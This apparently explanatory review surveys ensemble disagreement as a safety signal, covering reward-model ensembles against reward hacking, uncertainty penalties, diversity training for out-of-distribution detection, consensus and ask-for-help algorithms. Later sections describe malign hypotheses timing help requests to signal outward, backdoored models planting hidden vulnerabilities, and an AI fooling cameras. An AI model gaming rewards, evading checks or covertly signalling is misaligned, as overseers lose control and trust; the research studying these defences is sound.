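A reward model scores a language model's answers, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers, or to train the language model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both uses can lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the answers don't improve. As a defence, developers can average several reward models and subtract a penalty for disagreement:

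penalised score = mean − λ × variance.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In this invented example, three reward models score four answers, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Variance | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 2.67 | 6.67 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.67 | 4.67 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 5 | 18 | −4 |
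| D | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Ranking by model 3's scores alone would put C first, which only that model overrates. Ranking by the mean puts A first, which is the best answer. The disagreement penalty subtracts 1.33 points from A and nothing from D, because the models agree on D, so the penalised score puts D first, though it is as bad as C. Ranking by each answer's lowest score also puts D first. With a smaller penalty (λ below 0.375), A would stay first. But if all three models had given D a 9, D would have ranked first even by the plain mean.

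*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mean, the lowest score and the penalised score are all limits or approximations of one formula, −β log E[e^(−r/β)]. Here r is a member's score, E is the average over members, and a smaller β makes the rule more cautious. If every member gives the score c, the formula returns −β log e^(−c/β), which equals c for any β, so no rule in this family lowers a unanimous score.

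The scores can't reveal a shared error either. Three models may all score an answer 7 because it deserves a 7, or because it deserves a 2 and all three overrate it by 5. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in general and calculate how far a search can exploit such errors. If M judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance v, which is σ² divided by M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ), Kohli's formula for the number of effectively independent votes.

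If the system picks the best of K answers, the mean overstates the quality of the chosen answer by at most √(2v ln K) on average. This bound holds if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's and the judges share no constant bias on the question.

With σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 answers, the limit is 3.7 for one judge, 2.9 for five and 2.6 for infinitely many. With only ten answers, the limit for one judge is 2.1, so searching more answers can cancel the benefit of adding judges.

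### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. It labelled pairs of answers, and the much smaller ensemble members learned from those labels. The five members shared a pretrained base and training data and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, which set the final layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. In some tests, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

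They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. The gold score of the chosen answers was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, choosing by the plain mean eventually gave worse answers as the number of candidates grew, but choosing by the penalised score or the lowest score did not.

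They also used reinforcement learning to train a language model against the ensembles. Both cautious rules reduced reward hacking, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty, which discourages the language model from moving far from its original behaviour. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which lowered performance.

With noisy labels, disagreement among the reward models rose about 2.5-fold when training used their mean score, but only about 20% when it used the penalised score. The penalty steered the language model towards answers on which the reward models agreed, and in this test those answers were better. But the gold model defined quality, so any bias that the reward models learned from it counted as correct. With real human labels, such a bias could be an error that the reward models share.

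In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries. The first two tasks used human preference data. The team pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining.

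The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they differed when used to select answers. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave those picks 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Models that share a pretraining run therefore share some of their overestimates.

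A larger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with ordinary output from the language model. It rated the chosen summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had picked it, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining had, and 90.0% when an ensemble with separate pretraining had. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores did not help. The rates for the two ensembles were then 87.2% and 89.5%.

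Reinforcement learning optimised harder against the reward models. The table shows the larger model's scores on the assistant task when the ensembles used the smallest reward models. Halving the KL penalty lets the language model move further from its original behaviour.

| Reward used in training | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
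| Shared pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Separate pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Separate pretraining helped much more than penalising disagreement. With the smaller KL penalty, penalising disagreement slightly improved the result for the ensemble with shared pretraining but made it considerably worse for the one with separate pretraining.

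Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, but none eliminated it. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were in list form, compared with about 50% of the model's answers after training against an ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Summaries trained for factual consistency got shorter and contained fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can move answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

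### Results from 2026

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) later proved a version of that conclusion for reward models produced independently by the same training process. As the ensemble grows, optimising its mean gives results that approach those of optimising the process's average reward. The gap between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models, so quadrupling n halves it. If the average reward equals true quality, the results approach the ideal, but if it is biased, adding models brings them closer to what optimising the biased reward would produce.

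Afrin and Shihab tested five judges on 120 school-level mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and at least one was correct for 44 problems. The best single judge picked a correct answer on 9 problems, the plain mean of all five on 12, and the penalised score on 13. The one-problem difference between the plain mean and the penalised score is no evidence that the penalty helps.

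In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied judges that reject correct answers. They trained two language models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if a judge marked it correct and 0 if the judge marked it wrong, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. The models never learned to abstain under lenient judges, so Yue and Vance made the judges strict. The strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire.

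Only 12 of the correct answers to the 750 training questions were about capitals of former states. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12. On new questions, the two trained models then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they could previously name. Voting didn't help because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

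Training also widened the gap between former and present-day states. One judge rejected 84% of correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The language model trained with that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. Testing the judge on fixed answers would therefore have given a poor estimate of how often the trained model refused.

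Other mistakes spread much less. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer to one question, the language model memorised that answer, but almost none of the effect carried over to new questions. Shared errors seem most harmful when they concern a recognisable kind of question or answer, such as questions about former states or answers written as lists, because the model can learn them as general rules during training.

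All of these experiments trained small language models or none at all, so they don't show how much ensembles help in training the largest models.

### Leaving the data in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed record of past actions and their results. In the model-based version, several networks are trained on the record to predict what each action will do, and the agent trains on their predictions. It may learn actions that work only because the predictions are wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual remedy, which replaces the reward r for an action with r − λu, where u is the model's uncertainty, typically measured by ensemble disagreement. This penalty should keep the agent close to the recorded data, but it is small where the networks make the same wrong prediction, so the agent can still learn actions that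 depend on those errors.

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well such penalties track the networks' true errors for two simulated robots, one that runs and one that hops. They first used recorded data from behaviour the networks had not seen. Then they trained agents on the networks' predictions without a penalty, kept the agents whose predicted rewards most exceeded their real ones, and replayed those agents' actions in the real simulator. The table gives rank correlations between penalty and error, where 1 means that both rank all cases in the same order.

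| Robot and penalty | Recorded data | Agents that exploited the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Runner, largest difference between two networks | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Runner, ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Hopper, largest difference between two networks | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Hopper, ensemble standard deviation | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(The standard deviation includes each network's own estimate of noise as well as their disagreement.)

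For the runner, the penalties looked considerably more reliable on the recorded data than on the agents' own behaviour, but for the hopper there was little difference. These agents trained without a penalty, so nothing pushed them towards errors on which the networks agreed. Training with a penalty could weaken the correlation further. Lu and colleagues also found that successful penalties tracked prediction error more closely than distance from the data, and could be low far from any recorded data. This is harmless where the predictions are right, but it means the penalty doesn't always keep the agent near its data.

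These penalties may correct more than prediction error. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that methods of this kind failed completely on most tasks when the real simulator replaced the learned networks. The real simulator makes no prediction errors, so there was nothing to penalize. Something else must have caused those failures, and the penalty may have been partly compensating for it in runs with learned networks.

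### Boats that go where the ensemble is unsure

A system can also leave its training distribution by seeking out uncertainty. In *Better Calibrated, Better Planned*, Casado-Pérez, Popović and colleagues (2026) simulated four robot boats mapping an oil spill. A model fills in the map from the boats' scattered measurements and estimates its uncertainty at each point. A planner uses these estimates to decide where the boats go next, and their new measurements go back into the model.

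The neural networks were trained on measurements from random paths, where a median of 22% of the measured points were on the spill. When the networks' uncertainty guided the boats, 49% to 82% of the points were on the spill. With a planner that looks several steps ahead, the error of a five-member deep ensemble fell to 0.074 after a fifth of the mission, on a scale where 1 is a point fully covered in oil. It then rose to 0.135 as the boats collected more data, while the ensemble's average uncertainty fell.

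The table compares the ensemble with three other methods. Evidential deep learning uses a single network that outputs a distribution over possible predictions. Calibration error, multiplied here by 1,000, measures the gap between the predicted variance and the actual squared error.

| Method | Error, random paths | Error, guided mission | Calibration error, random paths | Calibration error, guided mission |
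|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning | 0.036 | 0.020 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.084 | 0.135 | 8.1 | 71.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.100 | 0.067 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Gaussian process | 0.118 | 0.054 | 11.3 | 5.3 |

Guided missions collected more measurements than the random paths, so error should have fallen, and it did for every method except the ensemble. The ensemble ranked second on random paths but last on guided missions, a drop that a developer who tested only on random paths would not have expected.

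The evidential network's error was also 0.020 when it drew the map from the ensemble-guided boats' measurements, so the ensemble's choice of locations was not the problem. The ensemble's own maps were poor because its members had not trained on measurements so concentrated on oil. To test this explanation, Casado-Pérez and colleagues applied the same paths to a different spill. The share of measurements on oil fell from 56% to 41%, and the gap between the ensemble's error and the evidential network's fell from 0.116 to 0.064.

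The ensemble's uncertainty still ranked points on the map fairly well by their error. But the size of the uncertainty was wrong, so a flag with a fixed threshold would probably have gone off less often as the map got worse. The uncertainty combined disagreement with each network's own estimate of noise, so the tests don't show how disagreement alone behaved. The evidential network was by far the most accurate on random paths, so its success doesn't come only from better uncertainty estimates.

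### When a penalty beats no penalty

Penalising disagreement is often better than using a single model or ignoring uncertainty. *MOPO* (2020), which introduced an early penalty method for offline reinforcement learning, reports significantly better results with a disagreement penalty than with none. But on tasks that took the agent outside its data, a penalty based on the networks' own predicted variance did better than the disagreement penalty.

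The disagreement penalty is most likely to help when the ensemble's members make different mistakes, because they then disagree where the score is wrong. Limiting the search, with fewer candidates or a KL penalty, also helps. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss from a faulty reward model grows exponentially as its errors grow or the KL penalty shrinks. Developers should also compare the penalised score with the plain mean, since the mean accounted for most or all of the gain in several of the tests above.

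Agreement can be a good training signal if someone has checked how often the agreed answer is right. Yue and Vance asked an untrained language model each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers matched, they rewarded that answer in training, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Across six combinations of model and dataset, this method scored on average within 0.2 points out of 100 of training with the correct answers. The exception was one model on a trivia dataset, which scored 3.4 points lower. Its answers were right half the time only when about 29 of the 32 matched, so a threshold of 20 rewarded many confident mistakes. Raising the threshold to 27 fixed the problem, but finding the right threshold required questions with known answers.

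## Attempts to make disagreement more reliable

The second premise of the argument for the flag is that an ensemble's members make different predictions where the data do not constrain them. Ordinary training does not ensure that members differ on an unfamiliar input, so this premise can fail without anyone noticing. Some researchers have tried to make it true by rewarding members for differing.

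### Training members to differ

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train one classifier in the normal way, then train a second one with a penalty for agreeing with the first. The penalty applies to a set of unlabelled inputs, which should include OOD examples. With two classes, the second classifier minimises

(1/N) [Σ ℓ(h₂(x), y) + α Σ A(x)].

The first sum covers the N labelled training examples, and ℓ is the usual classification loss. The second sum covers the unlabelled inputs, and α sets the strength of the penalty, which is

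A(x) = −ln[p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)].

Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first classifier gives to class 0, and so on. If each classifier picked a label at random according to its own probabilities, the expression in brackets would be the chance that the two labels differ.

Suppose the first classifier gives a new photograph a 0.99 probability of eczema. The penalty is 3.9 if the second classifier also gives 0.99, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and 0.02 if it gives 0.01. The penalty is therefore lower for a confident contradiction than for an uncertain prediction, and confident contradictions produce a high disagreement score.

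Pagliardini and colleagues tested the method on images like those of Shah and colleagues, in which a digit is stacked on a photograph of a car or truck. Either part is enough to classify the training images, but only the photograph predicts the correct class in the test images. Ordinary training scored 50.0%, which is chance. The better of two classifiers trained to differ scored 73.3% when the unlabelled images came from the test distribution, but only 58.0% when the unlabelled images contained photographs of other things, such as frogs and cats. A second classifier that relies on the photograph would disagree with the first on a zero stacked on a truck, but one that scores 58.0% has learned little about cars and trucks.

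They also trained four-member ensembles on five CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as the unlabelled set, and tested on CIFAR-100. On the unfamiliar images, an ordinary ensemble's confidence was often above 90%, while that of the ensemble trained to differ was usually below 70%. Accuracy on familiar images fell slightly, from 92% to 91.2%. The results on unfamiliar images are histograms of averaged confidence, which don't give a false-alarm rate.

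Pagliardini and colleagues warn that the method fails if the unlabelled inputs are too easy to tell from the training data. The second classifier can then learn to disagree with the first on anything that resembles the unlabelled set and agree with it on everything else. This ensemble would miss any other kind of unfamiliar input.

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, take the unlabelled data from the place where the system is in use. In their example, a hospital collects X-rays for a week, and some of them may show a new disease. Developers make several copies of the trained classifier and give each copy a different made-up label for the whole batch. The copy with label c minimises

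Σ_S ℓ(f_c(x), y) + Σ_U ℓ(f_c(x), c),

where S is the labelled training set and U is the unlabelled batch.

In the skin clinic, one copy would be trained to label the whole batch eczema, another psoriasis and a third acne. An ordinary picture of psoriasis in the batch resembles many correctly labelled pictures of psoriasis, so the first copy has trouble learning to label it eczema. Nothing in the training set contradicts the made-up label for a new disease, so each copy learns it quickly. Training stops when accuracy on held-back pictures of familiar diseases peaks. By then, the copies should disagree about the new disease but still agree about the old ones. Țifrea and colleagues prove that such a stopping point exists for a two-layer network when the data fall into well-separated clusters.

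Their disagreement score is half the sum of the absolute differences between two members' probabilities, averaged over all pairs of members. The table compares three members trained this way with an ordinary ensemble of five, scored by the entropy of its averaged prediction. False alarms are the share of familiar images flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Ordinary AUROC | Ordinary false alarms | Trained to differ AUROC | Trained to differ false alarms |
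|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.92 | 22% | 1.00 | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.84 | 52% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Half the house-number digits, the other half | 0.92 | 31% | 0.95 | 27% |
| Half the CIFAR-10 classes, the other half | 0.80 | 61% | 0.89 | 43% |
| Half the CIFAR-100 classes, the other half | 0.78 | 65% | 0.81 | 59% |

The method nearly solved the far-OOD tests but still raised many false alarms on the near-OOD ones. Diversity training also made the disagreement score much better than the entropy of the averaged prediction, with average AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.77 for five-member ensembles trained to differ. The two scores performed about equally well for ordinary ensembles (0.86 and 0.87).

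These results depend on the unlabelled batch containing the kind of input that the flag should catch. Half of each batch was OOD, and the OOD test images came from the same source as those in the batch. Detection still worked when Țifrea and colleagues corrupted the new-class images at test time, but those images belonged to classes already in the batch. The method can get around the limits on learnability because the unlabelled data provide information about OOD inputs that familiar training data alone can't. But it can't help with the first patient who has a new disease, and Țifrea and colleagues say it isn't suited to real-time detection or very rare outliers.

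### Diversity without unlabelled data

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, do without OOD examples. They apply the agreement penalty to the training set itself, mainly to the examples that the ensemble finds hard. The loss is

L = L_main + λ/(NM(M − 1)) Σ_n Σ_{m<l} w_n A(p_m(x_n), p_l(x_n)).

L_main is the members' average classification loss, M is the number of members, and λ is the strength of the penalty. A is the penalty from *Agree to Disagree*, adapted to many classes by comparing one model's top class with all other classes combined. The weight w_n is the ensemble's loss on example n divided by the square of the average loss in the current batch.

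If the average loss is 0.5, an example with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 8 and one with a loss of 0.1 gets 0.4. Early in training, when the average loss might be 5, a typical example gets a weight of 0.2. The members therefore learn the task first and start to differ later. To save computing power, Rubinstein and colleagues penalise one random pair of members per batch and train only the last two layers of a large pretrained network.

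They also propose a new disagreement score. For each class, it takes the highest probability any member gives, then averages these over the classes. If every member gives one class a probability of 1, the score is proportional to the number of different classes they predict. The table gives AUROCs for five-member ensembles trained on ImageNet. Average confidence is the highest class probability in the averaged prediction.

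| Ensemble and score | Mild corruption | Heavy corruption | Plants and animals | Other new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, confidence | 0.615 | 0.833 | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| Ordinary, average confidence | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Ordinary, disagreement | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| Trained to differ on unlabelled data, disagreement | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| Trained to differ on hard examples, disagreement | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

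Disagreement among the ordinary members was nearly useless for finding new classes, probably because they shared all but their last two layers. Training members to differ on unlabelled data made disagreement work better than a single model's confidence on every test except mild corruption, and training them to differ on hard examples made it work better on all four tests. With hard examples, the gain over the single model was large for corrupted images but small for plants and animals, where there was little room for improvement. Varying the training settings between members and scoring the ensemble by average confidence gave 0.969 on plants and animals.

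Sharing most of a network also limits diversity training. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that if a shared pretrained network has discarded a feature, no classifier built on top of it can use that feature. Each member would then treat inputs that differ only in that feature as identical, however strongly the loss rewards disagreement.

### Why the members also dispute ordinary inputs

The ensemble that best detected corrupted images classified only 1.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, and its five members gave five different answers on average. It could still detect corruption because its disagreement score rose slightly, from 3.98 on ordinary photographs to 4.16 on mildly corrupted ones and 4.46 on heavily corrupted ones. A developer could run the ensemble alongside a separate classifier, but could not treat a split vote as a warning, because the vote was nearly always split.

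A different setting of the same method was best at detecting new classes, but its accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 85.4% for a single model. Its members gave an average of 1.36 different answers per ordinary photograph. When members disagree, they give between two and five different answers, so they disagreed on between 9% and 36% of ordinary photographs. For ordinary ensembles, which averaged 1.05 answers, the range is about 1% to 5%. Flagging every input on which members disagree would therefore produce more false alarms after diversity training.

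One cause is that members may have to use weaker features to differ. Suppose one classifier relies on a feature that is right for 99% of ordinary inputs, and another relies on a feature that is right for 90%. The first is right and the second is wrong on at least 9% of ordinary inputs, so they disagree on those. If they are never wrong on the same input, they disagree on 11%.

The penalty can also act directly on ordinary inputs. Rubinstein and colleagues apply it to hard training examples, which by definition come from the familiar distribution. If two skin conditions look alike in a photograph, members that learn to disagree about that photograph will also disagree about similar ones in the clinic. In the method of Țifrea and colleagues, the unlabelled batch includes ordinary pictures with made-up labels. As training continues, the copies learn more of these labels and disagree more on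 ordinary pictures.

Early stopping limits this, but Țifrea and colleagues found that it could also end training before the copies had learned the made-up labels for the new classes, so the ensemble didn't disagree on all of the new-class images. The copies take longer to learn these labels when the new classes closely resemble the old ones. Stopping later would catch more of the new-class images but raise more false alarms.

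### Adding other signals

A system can use evidence other than disagreement to detect out-of-distribution inputs, instead of making members disagree. It can then flag an input on which every member agrees, so the second premise matters less.

Averaging the members' own uncertainty takes less computation than the other attempts to make disagreement more reliable. It helps when the members are all uncertain about an input, as in the tests by Xia and Bouganis, where average energy, an uncertainty score, beat disagreement by a wide margin. It can't help when all the members give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

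A detector based on internal features can sometimes catch such confident mistakes, because an unfamiliar photograph may produce unusual values in a hidden layer even when the output looks normal. Țifrea and colleagues tested one such detector, the Gram method, which needs no OOD examples. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a threshold that caught 95% of house numbers, it raised false alarms on 2% of familiar images, compared with 22% for the ordinary ensemble. But it was worse at detecting new CIFAR-10 classes, with false alarms on 85% of familiar images, compared with 61% for the ensemble.

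These results suggest that the two detectors could complement each other, one for images that look different and the other for new classes that look similar. Țifrea and colleagues did not test the combination. Whether it helps depends on how much the detectors' misses overlap. Suppose a disagreement flag misses 600 out of 1,000 OOD inputs and a feature detector misses 300. If the misses are independent, 180 inputs get past both detectors. If the 300 are all among the 600, then 300 get past both, and the disagreement flag catches nothing the feature detector misses.

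Combining detectors can also increase false alarms. If each of two detectors flags 5% of ordinary inputs and the system responds to either, it will flag between 5% and 10% of them, or 9.75% if the false alarms are independent. Developers could keep the total at or below 5% by setting each detector to flag 2.5%, but each would then miss more of the inputs it is meant to catch. In the monitor tests by Feng and colleagues, combining detectors raised recall by about 7 percentage points, and nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations set off an alarm.

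The two signals are most likely to miss the same inputs when both come from the same features. The network in Li and colleagues' experiment had nearly the same features for dogs as for cats, so it would classify a dog as a cat, and a detector based on those features would not flag the dog as unusual. Five such networks could all predict "cat" without any of their five detectors flagging the input.

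A detector that works from the image itself, or from a network trained for another purpose, would not automatically have this blind spot. One option is a generative model, which learns how probable each image is, but in preliminary tests Țifrea and colleagues found that these models did poorly on near-OOD data. Large pretrained networks did better when the images resembled their pretraining data, but not on house numbers, clothing or X-rays of unknown diseases.

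A system could also ignore disagreement and ask for help whenever an input is far from its training examples. The difficulty is then choosing a distance measure that is large whenever the right action changes. For example, a vase on the counter may change how a robot should make coffee but alter only a few hundred pixels, while a change in lighting alters every pixel without affecting the task.

Combining several weak signals also fails when the strongest feature they share is the wrong one. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied how to find out, without reliable labels, whether a language model represents a statement as true. They combined the scores of several linear probes on the model's internal activations. On a set of political claims, other methods classified the claims by political leaning, but one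 ensemble did not. On a set of online comments, no ensemble avoided the misleading feature, toxicity. Ensembles helped only occasionally across the study. The ensembles were weighted sums of scores, so the study doesn't show whether disagreement between the probes would have revealed the problem.

### Asking when plausible models differ

The fourth premise requires a fallback that prevents harm, but the methods above don't specify what the system should do after an alarm. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent with a built-in fallback. The agent imitates a human demonstrator and hands control to that person when its leading hypotheses differ on what the demonstrator would do.

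The agent begins with a list of hypotheses, each with a prior weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. It then ranks the hypotheses from highest weight to lowest and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. For example, suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.1. The agent keeps the second hypothesis, because 0.3 is more than a tenth of 0.9. It drops the third, because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98, and also drops the fourth.

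The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the probability left over. Suppose one hypothesis gives 0.7 to moving left and 0.3 to moving right, while the other gives 0.4 and 0.6. The agent moves left with probability 0.4, moves right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.3.

If the true description of the demonstrator is among the remaining hypotheses, the agent, acting on its own, is never more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action. Suppose the coffee robot has two hypotheses, that the demonstrator always moves straight ahead and that the demonstrator always moves around a vase. Each action has zero probability under one of the hypotheses, so the robot is certain to ask. The argument for the flag needed unconstrained members to differ, but this algorithm needs only one correct hypothesis,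 because a single hypothesis that gives an action zero probability is enough to block it.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays among the leading ones for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, that is at least 99%. They also prove that the agent asks less and less often. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and there are |A| possible actions, then

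E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

With the same numbers and two actions, the right side of the bound is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. An agent taking one step a minute could ask at every step for about nine billion years without exceeding that, so the bound is too loose to predict how often the agent will ask in practice.

 

A small simulation gave a much better result. The demonstrator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and the agent had about half a million hypotheses about the clients' tastes. Over 32,768 steps, the agent asked the demonstrator for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations. Clients would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes, but none left in 20 runs.

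Another theorem bounds the probability of harmful events. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control, it stays unlikely with the agent in control, although the bound improves slowly as the event gets rarer. Unlike earlier theory, the theorem applies even if the environment doesn't restart after a mistake, but it assumes that an action has the same consequences whether the demonstrator or the agent chooses it.

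These results depend on the true hypothesis being on the list. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption a main weakness of their results and write that it is infeasible in many contexts. The simulation was set up so that the assumption held. If every hypothesis on the robot's list predicts that the demonstrator will move straight ahead, the robot breaks the vase without asking, as a robot using an ordinary ensemble would.

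### Can a bad hypothesis exploit the request for help?

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski considers a general version of this idea, which he calls the consensus algorithm. The system keeps a list of hypotheses, perhaps from training a network 100 times, and acts only if they agree. If they disagree, it asks for feedback and drops the hypotheses that were wrong.

Demski is concerned with malign hypotheses, which predict well but aim to cause harm at some point. If at least one hypothesis on the list is benign and as accurate as the others, the malign ones can't control what the system does. They can only agree with the benign hypothesis or block the action by disagreeing.

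Blocking still gives malign hypotheses some influence, because it lets them determine when the system asks for help. Demski objected that a malign hypothesis could make the system request help at the worst moment, such as when a self-driving car has to swerve and its driver is in the middle of a drink. It could also use the timing of requests to send signals to the outside world. Demski expected a sufficiently intelligent adversary to be able to exploit any such channel.

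Cohen replied that a hypothesis can misuse the request only once, because the demonstrator's answer disproves it and removes it from the list. Choosing one moment out of a million conveys about 20 bits of information, which Cohen did not consider dangerous. In the car example, the agent imitates what the driver would do if asked to take over at that moment. If the driver would crash, accurate hypotheses predict the crash, and the car crashes whether or not the agent asks the driver. Cohen suggested warning drivers a few steps in advance, so that the agent learns from people who are ready to take over.

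This reply limits how much a single hypothesis can signal, but the system can be no safer than the person it calls on. The fourth premise therefore still depends on how well people handle a sudden request.

Demski and Cohen also disagreed about whether a good hypothesis would stay on the list. Demski imagined an agent that imitates someone called Sally and has two hypotheses, one that includes her views on butter and another that includes her views on flowers. If the good hypothesis is the one about flowers and butter becomes important, the good hypothesis may drop off the list and leave only malign ones. Cohen answered that there should be good and malign versions of both hypotheses, and that a capable system could combine the information in them.

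Demski argued that repeating the same training procedure may produce much the same result each time, so 100 networks may not include a good one. Cohen agreed that training from vast numbers of random starts wouldn't help much, and thought that finding diverse hypotheses inside neural networks needed further research. The experiments on simplicity bias support Demski's argument, since separately trained networks often relied on the same feature.

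### Consensus between generative models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) makes an assumption about how many models are safe, instead of assuming a single correct hypothesis. Its method is for models that generate text, code or images, and it uses the probability that each model assigns to an output. If one model plants a hidden vulnerability in a program, a person may be unable to see it, but the other models would probably have been very unlikely to write that program.

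Developers choose s, the number of models they assume are safe, out of k models in total, and R, the maximum number of attempts. On each attempt, the algorithm picks a model at random, takes one output from it, and accepts the output with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it accepts nothing in R attempts, it abstains.

Suppose k is 3 and s is 2. If the models give an output probabilities of 0.010, 0.012 and 0.014, it has a 92% chance of acceptance (0.011/0.012). If one model gives an output a probability of 0.5 and the other two give it one in a million, its chance of acceptance is about six in a million.

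The guarantee follows from this ratio. On one attempt, the probability of drawing and accepting a particular output equals the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. That can't exceed the average over any s models, including the s safest. Over R attempts, the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to define what counts as unsafe or know which models are safe.

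If the safe models write a hidden vulnerability once in a billion answers and R is 100, the risk is at most one in ten million. The bound is useless if the safe models often fail. Kalai (2025), in the talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, gives the example of models with a 5% chance of giving in to an attempt to bypass their safety training. With R = 10, the bound is 50%.

The method can abstain too often to be useful because, as Kalai and colleagues say, even harmless language models may overlap very little in how they answer the same question. The chance of abstaining is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give each output. With R = 100, this chance is 0.6% if Z is 0.05, but 90% if Z is 0.001.

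*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) includes a variant of its algorithm that abstains less often. When the variant accepts no output, a coin toss decides whether it abstains or returns one of the rejected outputs. This can remove some of the protection. Suppose two safe models and one malicious model have no overlap in their outputs, and the malicious model always gives the same unsafe output. The original algorithm would always abstain. The variant shortlists the two rejected outputs with the highest acceptance ratios, which are all zero here, and returns the one with the higher top probability. If it breaks ties at random and the safe models spread their probability over many outputs, it returns the unsafe output about 28% of the time.

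Consensus sampling requires only that enough models avoid the harmful output, not that they disagree about every unfamiliar input, so errors the models share are still dangerous. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against prompts that bypass the safety training of many models at once. Five copies of the coffee robot's network would not meet the method's requirement, since a mistake in one would probably be in all of them.

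### An alarm that any one model can raise

A system can also act on a warning from a single model, even if the others give no warning. One participant in a forum discussion proposed this for an AI that guards a diamond and might fool the cameras. The participant suggested training many different models to translate the AI's internal representation into human terms, and investigating if even one model's output indicated that the diamond was gone.

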